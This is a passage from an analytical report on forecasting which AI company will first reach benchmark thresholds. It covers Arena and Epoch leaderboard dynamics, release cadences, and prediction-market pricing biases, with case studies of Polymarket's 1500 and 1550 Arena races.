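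Many of these changes are also too small to be sure of. The median step from one record to the next was about 2 points, while the 90% confidence interval for a recent model spans about 6. In July, Epoch had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0. By September it had recalculated the scores, and Fable 5 was ahead by 162.5 to 161.7. Who led in late June therefore depends on when someone looked it up, so a question about which company will be first on such an index has to specify whether revisions count. Globaia, a site that uses Epoch's data, counts 12 changes in the leading company since GPT-4.

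Leads seem to be shorter on Arena than on Epoch's list, where they average 52 days. Smith, writing for an AI news site, reports an analysis by Arena in which the average top model stayed first for about 35 days, dropped out of the top five within five months and dropped out of the top ten after about seven.

Arena also has many near-ties. In October 2025, the site, then called LMArena, ranked four models from three companies joint first, with scores from 1441 to 1451. According to the bank MUFG's *The Evolution of Global AI LM Rankings* (2026), the gap between first and tenth place is often too small to be statistically significant.

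### How long each developer takes between releases

Developers across the industry are releasing flagship models much more often. Segreto's *The Release Clock* (2026) counted flagship releases from seven developers and found an average gap of 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. The first half of 2026 had 23 releases, or one every eight days. For OpenAI and Anthropic alone, 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) puts the gap at 73 days in 2023 and 18 in 2026.

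An industry-wide gap shrinks when new companies join or when a company adds a second product line, even if nobody works any faster. A race model needs each competitor's own gaps. These are the gaps between main releases, mostly from Epoch's dates:

| Developer and product line | Period | Days between releases, oldest first | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus | May 2025 to September 2026 | 75, 111, 73, 70, 42, 57, 60 | 70 |
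| OpenAI, GPT-5 to GPT-6 | August 2025 to September 2026 | 98, 28, 56, 28, 49, 77, 56 | 56 |
| Google, Gemini Flash | December 2025 to September 2026 | 153, 63, 23, 20 | 43 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | April to September 2026 | 92, 27, 28 | 28 |

OpenAI shows no speed-up here, as its first three gaps between releases and its last three both average 61 days. Anthropic's average fell from 86 days to 53. Google and Meta sped up the most, but their version numbers rose in small steps. In mid-2026, *Plotting AI model release cadence* found that only Anthropic and OpenAI, out of five developers, were speeding up. Most of Google's and Meta's quick releases came after that. By November, Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models, described Google's cadence as still accelerating.

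The average gap between releases depends heavily on which models are counted. 新智元 reports that Anthropic's average gap fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 days in the second, but the Opus releases it lists are 57 and 60 days apart. The 26-day average includes models from Anthropic's other lines.

The counts differ even more for OpenAI. *Plotting AI model release cadence* counts 11 major releases between early 2023 and mid-2026, while Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) counts 63, including minor versions and covering a slightly different period. Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI on the first count, with 13, but far behind on the second, with 27. The French company Mistral is second on Keenable's count, with 32 releases, but has never held Epoch's record.

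A forecaster should count only releases that could plausibly cross the threshold. Google's Flash models are hard to classify. They are the smaller, cheaper line, and Epoch's list shows no new model in the larger Pro line between February and mid-August 2026. But Gemini 3.7 Flash, released in August, scored higher than February's Pro model, though it was still about 5 points short of the record. For a threshold well above the current record, the most relevant gap is the time between record-setting models. Keenable's average of this gap over the last five records fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026.

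The gaps between releases are regular enough that it makes sense to call a release "due soon". OpenAI's gaps average 56 days with a standard deviation of 25, and Opus's average 70 days with a standard deviation of 22. If the chance of a release didn't depend on the time since the last one, the standard deviation would be about as large as the average. The earthquake researchers' warning against calling anything overdue therefore applies less strongly here. However, seven gaps is a small sample, and picking out the "main" releases probably makes a company look more regular than it is.

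Competitors' release dates aren't independent. In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic released a model on Tuesday, Meta and Google on Wednesday, and OpenAI on Thursday. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that this was partly because everyone was back from summer holidays. OpenAI and Anthropic also released models on the same day on 5 February and 22 September. They made six and eight flagship releases in those nine months, so chance alone would produce an average of about 0.2 same-day releases, or 0.4 if both companies release only from Tuesday to Thursday. Two competitors could easily reach a threshold on the same day, which is another reason to read the tie rule.

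The leaderboard adds a further delay because it can list a model days or weeks after release. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Google's Flash models appeared on the text leaderboard on the day of release, Anthropic's models took one to nine days, and OpenAI's main models took three to 22. The slowest, GPT-5.6 Sol, came out on 9 July and appeared on 31 July, so a race that closed in mid-July would have ended without it. Scores can also change without a new release. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from a new source and warned that some scores would shift slightly, which could move a model across a threshold if it was a point or two short.

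### Results from systems nobody outside could use

In July 2025, two companies reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, with unreleased systems. MathArena, a project that tests publicly available models on new competitions, had just given the best of them the same problems. The top one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13 out of 42, below the 19 needed for bronze. On 19 July, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35, the threshold for gold, and that the company would not release a model this capable for several months. Google DeepMind announced the same score on 21 July.

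OpenAI was the first to announce its olympiad result, but its answers had been graded by former medallists at the company's request. The olympiad's own coordinators graded Google's answers, and Google said it had waited to announce because the organisers asked AI companies to. A forecasting question about which company would be first would have resolved to OpenAI if it counted announcements, but to Google if it required an official result.

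The best-known recorded forecasts were about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2021, the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 8% and at least 16% respectively. No odds on which company would be first seem to have survived. A forecaster relying on MathArena's results would have thought it nearly certain that no company would win gold, since the best public model was 22 points short.

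Outsiders had even less to go on with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, because there is no partial score for an unproved theorem. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The newsletter Understanding AI covered the proof in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

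Outsiders did have some general evidence beforehand. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that a Claude model had found a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures that experts had examined for two years. Ding's account of OpenAI's rush to work on the Navier–Stokes problem shows that companies were chasing famous problems and listening for rumours about each other. This was a good reason to raise the chance that some famous problem would be solved soon, but it was no evidence that it would be this problem and only weak evidence that it would be this company.

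Even recent inside knowledge might have been misleading, because the last part of the work seems to have gone much faster than the rest. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Confirming the result was easier because Alpöge had written the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

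### Private tests on Arena

Some hidden progress is on the public scoreboard itself, because Arena lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous names. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. The paper's other complaints, as listed by the programmer Simon Willison, are that Arena put models from a few companies, notably Google and OpenAI, into far more contests than others, and that it had removed 205 of 243 public models without announcing it. Arena replied that its policy prevents developers from simply reporting their best test result.

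A new model's Arena score typically has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, which is a standard deviation of about 5. If a company tests 27 equally good variants, the highest score will on average be about 10 points above their true level by luck. This advantage disappears if Arena scores the released model on fresh votes, but lasts for a while if the votes from testing carry over. When the variants differ in quality, choosing the best one is a real improvement, and a company that tests many of them should be expected to make larger jumps.

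Private testing also means that some employees may know roughly what Arena score a model will get before the company announces it. That is nearly all they need to know to forecast which company will first reach a fixed Arena score.

Outsiders sometimes learn about unreleased models too, because people vote on the anonymous models. Arena's *March 2026* (2026) describes an image model that appeared without a name on 12 August 2025 and quickly became the most-voted model in the site's history. It was Google's, and the company released it two weeks later. A forecaster who follows Arena users' comments on strong anonymous models can sometimes learn of a release before its date is public, although guesses about who made a model are often wrong.

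### Trades by people who may have known

In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information in connection with prediction markets, including Polymarket. OpenAI confirmed the dismissal but did not name the employee or describe the trades, so it isn't clear whether any of them concerned a release date.

Unusual Whales, a firm that analyses trading data, flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket accounts as possible insider trades on events involving OpenAI, including product releases. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in October 2025, 13 accounts with no trading history bet about $309,000 in total on the correct outcome. These bets look suspicious, but judging them would also require knowing how many new accounts bet similar sums on dates that turned out to be wrong.

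One confirmed dismissal is enough to show that prices can contain inside information. If the price of a contract on a company's next release date jumps without any news, a forecaster should update the race forecast too. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of releasing a model before a race closes, and the model would have a 60% chance of crossing the threshold. Its chance of crossing in time is 30%. If the release-date contract then rises to 80 cents, that chance becomes 48%, even with no new information about the model's quality. The price of the race question may take longer to adjust, particularly if few people trade it.

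### Starting values for a forecast

The typical jump in Arena score from one model to its successor has to be estimated from snapshots. Cherry AI's *Model Rankings* (2026), which copies Arena's scores, lists Google's leading model at 1451 in October 2025 and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, at 1486 by February 2026. Anthropic's Opus models went from 1446 to 1471 to 1505 over the same period, so the jumps were 35, 25 and 34 points. Three jumps are a very small sample, and Arena may have adjusted its scale between the two snapshots.

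| Quantity | Starting value | Range seen |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between a leading developer's main releases | 8 to 10 weeks | 4 to 16 weeks |
| Jump in Arena score from one main model to the next | 30 points | 25 to 35 points |
| Step from one record to the next on Epoch's index | 2 points | 0.3 to 6.6 points |
| Time a model leads Epoch's index | 7 weeks | 2 to 15 weeks |
| Time a company leads Epoch's index | 11 weeks | 2 to 31 weeks |
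| Delay before a new model appears on Arena's text leaderboard | 3 days | 0 to 22 days |

The first two rows can serve as direct inputs to the release-jump model. In a six-month race, OpenAI or Anthropic would typically make about three main releases. A company 30 points short of an Arena threshold has roughly an even chance of crossing it at its next release, and one 50 points short will probably need two releases.

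These values make the traders' 2.5% for Anthropic in January 2026 look less reasonable. Anthropic's best model was about 29 points short of 1500, the size of one ordinary jump. Its last Opus release had come out in late November, so another was likely by March, and there was probably time for a second before the market closed on 30 June. Google, about 14 points short, deserved better odds than Anthropic, but Anthropic's chance was higher than 2.5%.

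## What large studies of market prices show

Large studies of market prices have mostly found that bettors and traders tend to price unlikely outcomes too high and likely ones too low, which is called the favourite-longshot bias. This is evidence against the common claim that forecasters overprice the current leader, but only indirect evidence, because exchanges record what traders paid for each contract and whether it paid out, not which competitor was ahead.

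### Long shots at the racetrack

Snowberg and Wolfers analysed all 6.4 million horse starts in the United States between 1992 and 2001 in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (2010). Betting on the favourite in every race lost 5.5% of the money staked, betting at random lost 23%, and betting on horses at odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost 61%. All three figures are losses because the track keeps a share of the bets. At exactly 100 to 1, a 61% loss means the horse wins about once in 259 races. If bets on it lost only the average 23%, it would win about once in 131.

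The same pattern appears in British and Australian races, and researchers have known of it since 1949. The main exceptions are races in Hong Kong and Japan.

Bettors might like risk and accept a worse return for a small chance of a large win, or they might overestimate how often long shots win. The odds on single winners fit both explanations equally well, so Snowberg and Wolfers tested them on exactas, which are bets on the first two horses in order. Suppose horse A is at 4 to 1 and horse B is at 9 to 1. A bettor who doesn't care about risk would take those odds to mean chances of 1/5 and 1/10. By Harville's formula, the chance that A wins and B comes second is then 0.2 × 0.1 / 0.8, or 2.5%, which corresponds to odds of 39 to 1. Bettors who like risk would accept shorter odds on such an unlikely result. The actual average was 39 to 1, which supports the explanation that bettors overestimate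 long shots.

The misjudgement model came closer than the risk-loving model to the actual price for 58% of about 198,000 exactas, and for 71% of about 138,000 bets on the first three horses in order. Both models are rough: the misjudgement model missed the exacta prices by 28% on average, and the risk-loving model by 34%. If the misjudgement model is right, forecasters who never bet may misjudge small probabilities in the same way.

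### Why distant deadlines pull prices towards 50%

Race questions often stay open for months. Page and Clemen (2013) studied long-running markets in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, using about 513,000 trades in 1,787 markets on Intrade, a prediction exchange. Nearly all of these markets lasted a month or more. Contracts at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and contracts at 80 cents paid out 87.4% of the time. In political markets, the rates were 10.9% and 92.8%, while prices in other markets were only slightly off. The gap between price and payout rate was larger for trades made more than 100 days before the market ended.

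Their explanation is that a trader's money is tied up until the contract settles. Suppose traders want 10% more at settlement than they pay today. At a price of 80 cents, a buyer has to believe that the chance is above 88%. A seller risks only 20 cents and has to believe that it is below 78%. Traders who put the chance between 78% and 88% stay out. That range extends eight points above the price but only two below it, so more buyers than sellers usually drop out and the price falls. At 20 cents, a buyer has to believe that the chance is above 22%, and a seller that it is below 12%, so more sellers than buyers usually drop out and the price stays too high.

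Traders don't correct the price because buying at 80 cents and waiting earned only about 9% on average, a poor return if the money is locked up for most of a year. Page and Clemen found that only traders who don't mind waiting could profit from the bias. The bias should be smaller on exchanges that pay interest on open positions.

The model doesn't fit all prices. It implies that nobody would buy above 91 cents, but people did, and prices very close to zero or one dollar were about right. Page and Clemen suggest that some traders at those prices bet for enjoyment or to send a signal to others.

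### Reading a recalibration slope

A much larger study covers the exchanges that now list AI race questions. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Le measured the bias with a single number, the slope b, which turns a price p into a corrected probability:

p^b / (p^b + (1 − p)^b)

The formula turns the price into odds, raises them to the power b, and turns the result back into a probability. A slope of 1 leaves the price unchanged. A slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, so favourites are too cheap, and a slope below 1 means that prices are too extreme.

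For political contracts on Kalshi between a week and a month before they close, the slope is 1.83. A contract trading at 70 cents has odds of 70/30, or 2.33, and 2.33^1.83 is 4.7, so the corrected probability is 4.7/5.7, or about 83%. By the same formula, a contract at 30 cents has about a 17% chance.

The table gives some of Le's slopes for Kalshi. The last column adjusts a price of 70 cents using the slope for contracts more than a month from closing.

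| Category | 3 to 6 hours before closing | 1 to 2 days | 1 week to 1 month | More than 1 month | What 70 cents means more than a month ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.32 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 81% |
| Sports | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 81% |
| Crypto | 1.07 | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 76% |
| Finance | 1.03 | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.20 | 73% |
| Weather | 0.73 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 76% |
| Entertainment | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 69% |

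More than a month ahead, favourites were too cheap in every category except entertainment, where their prices were about right. This is the opposite of the common complaint and agrees with Page and Clemen's result from a different exchange and an earlier period.

The sizes are much less certain than the direction. On Polymarket, the slope for politics more than a month ahead was only 1.08, which turns 70 cents into 71% instead of 81%. Le estimates that roughly half of the variation in the Kalshi slopes is noise, because trades on the same event all depend on one outcome. The formula above also leaves out an intercept, which corrects for "Yes" contracts that pay out too often or too rarely at every price. The intercept was small for politics on average, but in crypto its typical size was 0.41, enough to turn 50 cents into 60% or 40%.

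Two of Le's choices limit how far the slopes apply to AI races. The sample leaves out trades below 5 cents and above 95 cents, so the slopes don't apply to a contract at 2.5 cents. Le also placed Polymarket's technology launches in a group called "Other", which holds 42.5% of that exchange's contracts, and didn't estimate a slope for that group.

### Where traders overprice favourites

Weather is the clearest case where the complaint is justified. *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) studies markets on the day's highest temperature in ten cities. Each market usually has seven to eleven temperature ranges, exactly one of which wins, so its structure is much like that of a race question.

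Six hours before the day's peak, ranges that traded at 75 to 95 cents won about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied. Long shots below 10 cents were overpriced mainly 30 to 48 hours ahead, by less than one percentage point. Qiu and Qiu suggest that traders become too confident once only a few outcomes are plausible, though they didn't test this.

They calculated what betting against the favourites would have earned in a later month. The return was 51% after fees over 184 bets, but the 95% interval was wide, from about 2% to 103%. The calculation used average trade prices, and a real trader might have paid more.

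The result is a reason for caution in the last hours of a race, when everyone can see the standings and one company seems certain to win, but not a reason to lower a favourite's estimated chances months before the closing date.

### Counting contracts or counting races

*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) used 588 million Polymarket trades to show that studies of long shots can reach opposite conclusions from the same trades. It counted a purchase below 10 cents as a long shot and one at 90 cents or more as a favourite. Polymarket groups related contracts into what it calls an event, so a race question with ten options is one event with ten contracts.

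| What gets equal weight | Return on long shots | Return on favourites |
|---|---|---|
| Each contract | −6.3% | +0.28% |
| Each event | +4.1% | +0.39% |
| Each dollar spent | −19.3% | +0.83% |

An invented example shows how the sign of the average return can change with the weighting. Suppose nine yes-or-no questions each have one long shot that returns 20%, and a tenth event has 20 long shots that return −30% on average. Long shots gain 15% if each event counts equally, but lose 14% if each contract does, because 20 of the 29 contracts are in the tenth event. On Polymarket, too, long shots tended to have lower returns in events with more contracts. They also tended to have lower returns in events that attracted more spending on long shots, which explains the loss per dollar. The estimate of that loss is imprecise, with an interval from −47% to +8%.

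For a race with many entrants, the average over contracts is closer to the right comparison, since it gives crowded events most of the weight. But one long shot's win rules out all the others, so ten contracts in a race provide far fewer than ten independent tests. Returns also don't fall steadily as events get more crowded. In events with six to ten contracts, long shots lost 16% when each contract is weighted equally and gained 9% when each event is. In events with 26 or more contracts, they lost 34% by the first measure and 12% by the second. Long shots in very crowded races may therefore be overpriced, but there is no good basis for cutting all their prices by a fixed percentage.

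The errors are also tiny in probability terms. Long-shot buyers paid an average of 1.17 cents, and the contracts paid out about 0.94% of the time. Applying the loss per dollar to a contract priced at 2.5 cents would put its true chance at 2.0%, while applying the gain per event would put it at 2.6%. A forecaster who thinks such a competitor has a 10% chance needs a reason specific to that race.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also picked out, each month, the tenth of accounts that had favoured long shots most in the past. These accounts accounted for 27% of spending on long shots the next month and lost 22% of that money, while the other accounts lost 20%. So the losses don't come mainly from a small group of habitual gamblers. The way people bought made more difference. With each contract counted equally, buyers who accepted a seller's price lost 31%, while those who posted their own offer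 and waited lost 3.5%. Part of the apparent overpricing of long shots is therefore the cost of trading at once, which is a reason to use the midpoint between the best buy and sell offers instead of the last trade price.

Very little of this evidence concerns technology, which made up 1.0% of purchases and 0.6% of settled contracts (3,656). Its long shots lost 21% with each contract counted equally, and its favourites gained 0.8%, which is the usual pattern. But the interval for the long shots runs from −36% to −6%, and races between AI developers are only part of the category. Sports, with more than half of the settled contracts, had no favourite-longshot bias.

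### Favourites that trade below 50 cents

In a race with many entrants, the favourite often trades at 30 or 40 cents, but contracts at such prices seem to be overpriced. In Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data, contracts that traders bought at 35 to 40 cents paid out about 6 percentage points less often than the prices implied, while those bought at 60 to 65 cents paid out about 7 points more often. These middle prices had the largest errors on Polymarket, which fits poorly with the misjudgement theory from the racetrack. That theory predicts the largest errors at very small and very large probabilities.

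A favourite at 37 cents therefore looks too expensive when considered alone. But if the prices in a race add up to a dollar and exactly one outcome wins, traders who overprice some outcomes must underprice others by the same total. The table shows the result of applying a slope of 1.32, Le's average for contracts more than a month from closing, to an invented race.

| Competitor | Price | Corrected alone | Rescaled to total 100% |
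|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 40% | 37% | 49% |
| Two rivals, each | 20% | 14% | 18% |
| Two long shots, each | 10% | 5% | 7% |

The corrected figures add up to only 75%. Scaling them up to 100% raises the favourite from 37% to 49%, which is nine points above its market price instead of three points below. The 49% is shaky because Le estimated the slopes from separate contracts, not whole races. Still, the 37% can be right only if some other outcome, such as "none", is underpriced. Partition dependence, the bias towards equal shares, would also make this favourite underpriced, because an equal share here is 20%.

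### Whether an event happens and when

Who finishes first depends on when each competitor crosses the threshold, so it matters how much traders know about dates. Fan and colleagues measured this with 338 deadline ladders containing 1,551 Polymarket contracts on geopolitical events. On 21 February 2026, a week before the United States struck Iran, the contract for a strike by 28 February traded at 20 cents, the one for 31 March at 63 cents and the one for 31 December at 75 cents. These prices implied a 75% chance of a strike by the end of the year. If a strike did happen by then, the chance that it would come by 28 February was 20/75, or 27%.

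The log score of the forecast splits in the same way. With only these three contracts and base-2 logarithms, the score for whether is log₂(0.75), or −0.415 bits, and the score for when is log₂(0.267), or −1.907 bits. They add up to log₂(0.20), or −2.322 bits, so most of the penalty was for misjudging the date.

Fan and colleagues used 12,573 daily readings of the ladders to test how well prices forecast whether an event would happen and when. For the first question, they compared prices with how often events had happened on similar ladders with a similar time left. For the second, they compared prices with a forecast that used the market's total probability and assumed the same chance every day. Prices beat the first reference forecast by 0.25 bits per reading and the second by 0.04, so about one eighth of the information in prices was about timing.

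Even that may be an overestimate, since the interval for the timing part includes zero. Nearly all of the timing information came from days on which traders already gave the event at least a 50% chance. When traders gave it less than a 20% chance, prices predicted its date less accurately than assuming a constant daily chance did.

Suppose traders give Birch and Cedar, the companies from the invented race, a 90% chance each of reaching 1500 by December. These prices barely help forecast which will be first, because that depends almost entirely on when each company gets there.

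Technology races may be easier in this respect. Fan and colleagues' ladders covered only geopolitical events on one exchange, and came from just 45 storylines, such as the confrontation between the United States and Iran. Strikes and ceasefires follow no regular schedule, and the people planning them try to surprise someone. A day ahead, traders had priced the eventual outcome at 50 cents or more for all 51 central-bank decisions in the comparison group, compared with 56% of the geopolitical events. AI releases probably fall between central-bank decisions and geopolitical events, since companies choose dates in advance but outsiders only sometimes learn them.

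Where an exchange lists several deadlines for the same threshold, a forecaster should read them together. One test compared warnings that an event would happen within a week, with each method set to catch half of the events. Warnings based on all the deadlines were right 26.5% of the time, compared with 21.1% for warnings based on single contracts.

### The highest price and the furthest ahead

In all of these studies, a favourite is an outcome with a high price. A horse race has no leader when the betting closes, and a question about a strike on Iran never has one. A technology race usually has a leader, and traders may overprice that leader even if they underprice favourites in general.

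Suppose 100 contracts trade at 60 cents. Half are on the competitor that is ahead, and 54% of those pay out. The other half are on competitors that are behind but about to release something better, and 74% of those pay out. Overall, 64% of the contracts pay out, so favourites look underpriced by four points, even though the leaders are overpriced by six. None of these studies recorded the leaderboard on the day of each price, which would be necessary to test for this.

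Page and Clemen's explanation should apply to technology races better than any of the slopes, because waiting costs a trader the same whatever the contract is about. If a favourite trades at 70 cents in a race that closes in nine months, a forecaster with no other information has some reason to put its chances a few points above 70%. Using the 81% from Kalshi's political markets would be too bold, given the 71% from Polymarket's political markets. Going below 70% because the favourite is also the current leader would require evidence about this particular race, such as a strong rival whose next release is due first.

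## AI milestone markets and how they turned out

Arena markets allow a small test of whether traders overprice leaders, because the leaderboard that settles these markets also shows who was ahead when traders set each price.

### The race to 1500

On 16 January 2026, the prices of the five main outcomes in Polymarket's question on which company would first reach an Arena score of 1500 added up to 103 cents. Dividing each price by 1.03 gives the probabilities in the table. The table also shows each company's best score on 5 December, from LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), and the date when Arena next added one of that company's main models to the text leaderboard.

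| Outcome | Price, 16 January | Rescaled | Best score, 5 December | Next main model on Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 66 cents | 64.1% | 1491 | 19 February |
| xAI | 21.5 cents | 20.9% | 1481 | 25 February |
| None | 7.9 cents | 7.7% | | |
| OpenAI | 5.1 cents | 5.0% | 1457 | 5 March |
| Anthropic | 2.5 cents | 2.4% | 1471 | 6 February |

Google was the leader and the favourite, but Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached the leaderboard 13 days before Google's. Traders had also given OpenAI twice Anthropic's chance, although OpenAI's best score was 14 points lower.

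Anthropic probably reached 1500 between 6 and 13 February. Arena listed Opus 4.6 on 6 February and a version that reasons for longer on 9 February. Opus 4.6 was already in first place on 7 February, according to Ríos (2026), *Claude Opus 4.6, leader of the leaderboards*. On 13 February, Polymarket opened a question about 1550, which suggests that someone had reached 1500 by then.

Price records between those dates are incomplete. Accrue shows how far each contract moved before it settled, which implies earlier prices of 45.5 cents for Google, 23.9 for Anthropic, and 10.9 each for xAI and "none", but it doesn't date them. If they came after 16 January, as seems likely, Anthropic's price had risen almost tenfold before the result was certain, perhaps because Opus 4.6 was already out or because someone knew it was coming. Struct shows traders paying 99.9 cents for the Anthropic contract by about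 mid-February.

The release-jump model gives a rough estimate of what Anthropic's chance should have been. Arena had added main models from xAI, Google and Anthropic within nine days of each other in November, so none of the three was clearly due to release first. If every order of release was equally likely, and each new model gained 30 points on average with a standard deviation of 15, Google's next model would have a 92% chance of reaching 1500, xAI's 77% and Anthropic's 53%. Google would be the first to reach 1500 45% of the time, xAI 34% and Anthropic 21%.

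This calculation leaves out OpenAI and assumes that xAI improves as fast as the others. If Anthropic's average gain were only 20 points, its chance of being first would drop to 11%. A forecaster in January could have done the same calculation, although it's easier to pick a sensible model once the result is known. Google is still the favourite in the calculation, so the traders' clearest mistake was treating Anthropic as a long shot.

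Few people traded in this market. Accrue puts the total volume at $611,000, about a fiftieth of the volume on Polymarket's January question about the best AI model. DeepSeek ($95,000) and Z.ai ($80,000), two Chinese companies with almost no chance, each drew more trading than Google ($57,000). These figures depend on how a site counts. For the Anthropic contract, Struct reports $236,000 from 249 traders, while Accrue reports $139,000.

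### Why Google's 1501 did not count

In November 2025, Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* had already reported a score of 1501 for Gemini 3 Pro on the same leaderboard, above the 1500 mark. But the question was still open two months later, with Google trading at 66 cents.

The probable reason is that the contract used the leaderboard with style control off, while Google's figure seems to come from the default view, which has it on. Struct also lists a contract on whether a Gemini 3 model would reach 1500 with style control off by the end of 2025. Its last traders paid 99.9 cents for "No".

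Style control adjusts for an answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and list items, according to LMSYS (2024), the research group that started Arena. A forecaster can't convert a score with style control on into one with it off by adding a constant, because the gap varies by model. In late November 2026, Google's three best models scored 8 to 12 points higher with style control off, but Gemini 3 Pro must have scored lower with it off.

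A few points are a tiny difference in quality, since a model 10 points ahead wins only about 51% of votes against its rival. But here they probably decided who won. If the contract had used the default leaderboard and been open in November, Google would have been first.

Gemini 3 Pro's score also fell after its release, from 1501 to 1491 by 5 December. If Arena tested a model anonymously before release, it marks the model's score as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. The fall is about as large as the gain a company would get by chance from testing 27 equally good variants and releasing the one that scored best. A lucky first score can win a question on who will reach a threshold first, even if the score drops a week later.

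### The race to 1550

The next question has the same rules but a threshold 50 points higher, and it closes on 31 December 2026. The table gives prices in cents. The March figures come from PredictMarketCap (2026), a site that collects prices from several exchanges, and the May figures come from copies of Polymarket's *Which company's AI will first hit 1550 on Chatbot Arena in 2026?* The last row repeats the Accrue prices quoted earlier.

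| Date in 2026 | None | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March | 43 | not listed | 21 | 10 |
| 15 May | 56 | 35 | 9 | 2.7 |
| 18 May | 57 | 33 | 11 | 2.8 |
| Mid-2026 | 63.5 | 24 | 6 | 3.8 |

PredictMarketCap's March list has no price for Anthropic. The five listed prices add up to 81 cents, so if all the prices totaled a dollar, Anthropic and the other unlisted companies shared about 19 cents. Traders therefore gave Google at least as good a chance as Anthropic, although Anthropic was ahead on Arena. By May they favored Anthropic, a change Polymarket's page attributes to Claude Opus 4.7, which Arena had listed on 17 April.

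The release-jump model, which did well on the 1500 race, would have failed badly here. In February Anthropic had about 1505 points and was releasing a main model about every ten weeks, which left time for four more before the closing date. Assuming an average gain of 30 points per release, the release-jump model would have given Anthropic a more than 99% chance of passing 1550.

Anthropic's top score on Arena barely rose in the nine months of releases after Claude Opus 4.6. In early September, Opus 4.6 still scored 1505, one point behind Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5. On 22 November, the default leaderboard (Arena, 2026) listed Opus 4.6 at 1503 and the five later Anthropic models in the top 15 at 1501 to 1507, at most four points ahead of it.

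Models improved more on other tests over the same months, so perhaps voters comparing everyday answers can no longer easily tell the strongest models apart. Past jumps predicted the next ones poorly. A forecaster should have allowed for a slowdown that affected every release, as the simulation recipe does with its shared draws. Traders who paid 43 to 63 cents for "none" were much closer to what happened than a forecasting model that gave it a probability below 1%.

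Google then moved into the lead. On 24 November, its Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1539 with style control off, followed by two other Google models at 1528 and 1523, according to *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) on DeFi Rate, a site that covers prediction markets. Google was 11 points short of 1550 with five weeks left. Traders had priced it at 6 to 11 cents in May and mid-year.

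Google could still miss the 1550 threshold. It had put three Gemini 4 models on the leaderboard since 30 September. The second, Carbon, beat the first, Argon, by 11 points, but the third, Neon, scored lower than both. Carbon was still 11 points short of 1550. If half of Google's new models raise its best score, and half of those gains are at least 11 points, one more release has about a 25% chance of reaching 1550, provided it appears in time. Carbon's score could also drift upwards, but 11 points is more than the usual margin of error.

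If no company crosses the threshold, the winner will be "none", which has been the favourite since at least March. If Google crosses it, a company priced at about 10 cents will have beaten the company that led in May.

Trading in this market was even thinner than in the 1500 race. Volume on Polymarket rose from $52,778 on 15 May to $54,452 three days later, less than $600 a day. Orrery's *Will no company have an AI model hit 1550 on Chatbot Arena* shows a gap of 8 cents between the best offers to buy and sell, and no trades in the previous 24 hours. With the price at 58 cents, a trader would have paid about 62 cents to buy or received about 54 cents for selling, so someone who believed the chance was 60% had no reason to trade.

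### Monthly markets since August 2025

Polymarket runs a monthly question on which company has the best AI model, meaning the one at the top of Arena's text leaderboard when the month ends. Kalshi runs a similar question on named models. DeFi Rate lists the results:

| Month | Polymarket winner | Kalshi winner | Polymarket volume, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 |
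| September 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.9 |
| October 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.7 |
| November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 7.5 |
| December 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 36.3 |
| January 2026 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 29.0 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.5 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 16.2 |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 21.1 |
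| May 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 11.9 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 22.3 |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | no listed model | 8.2 |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 3.3 |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | no listed model | 4.2 |
| October 2026 | Google | no listed model | 4.2 |

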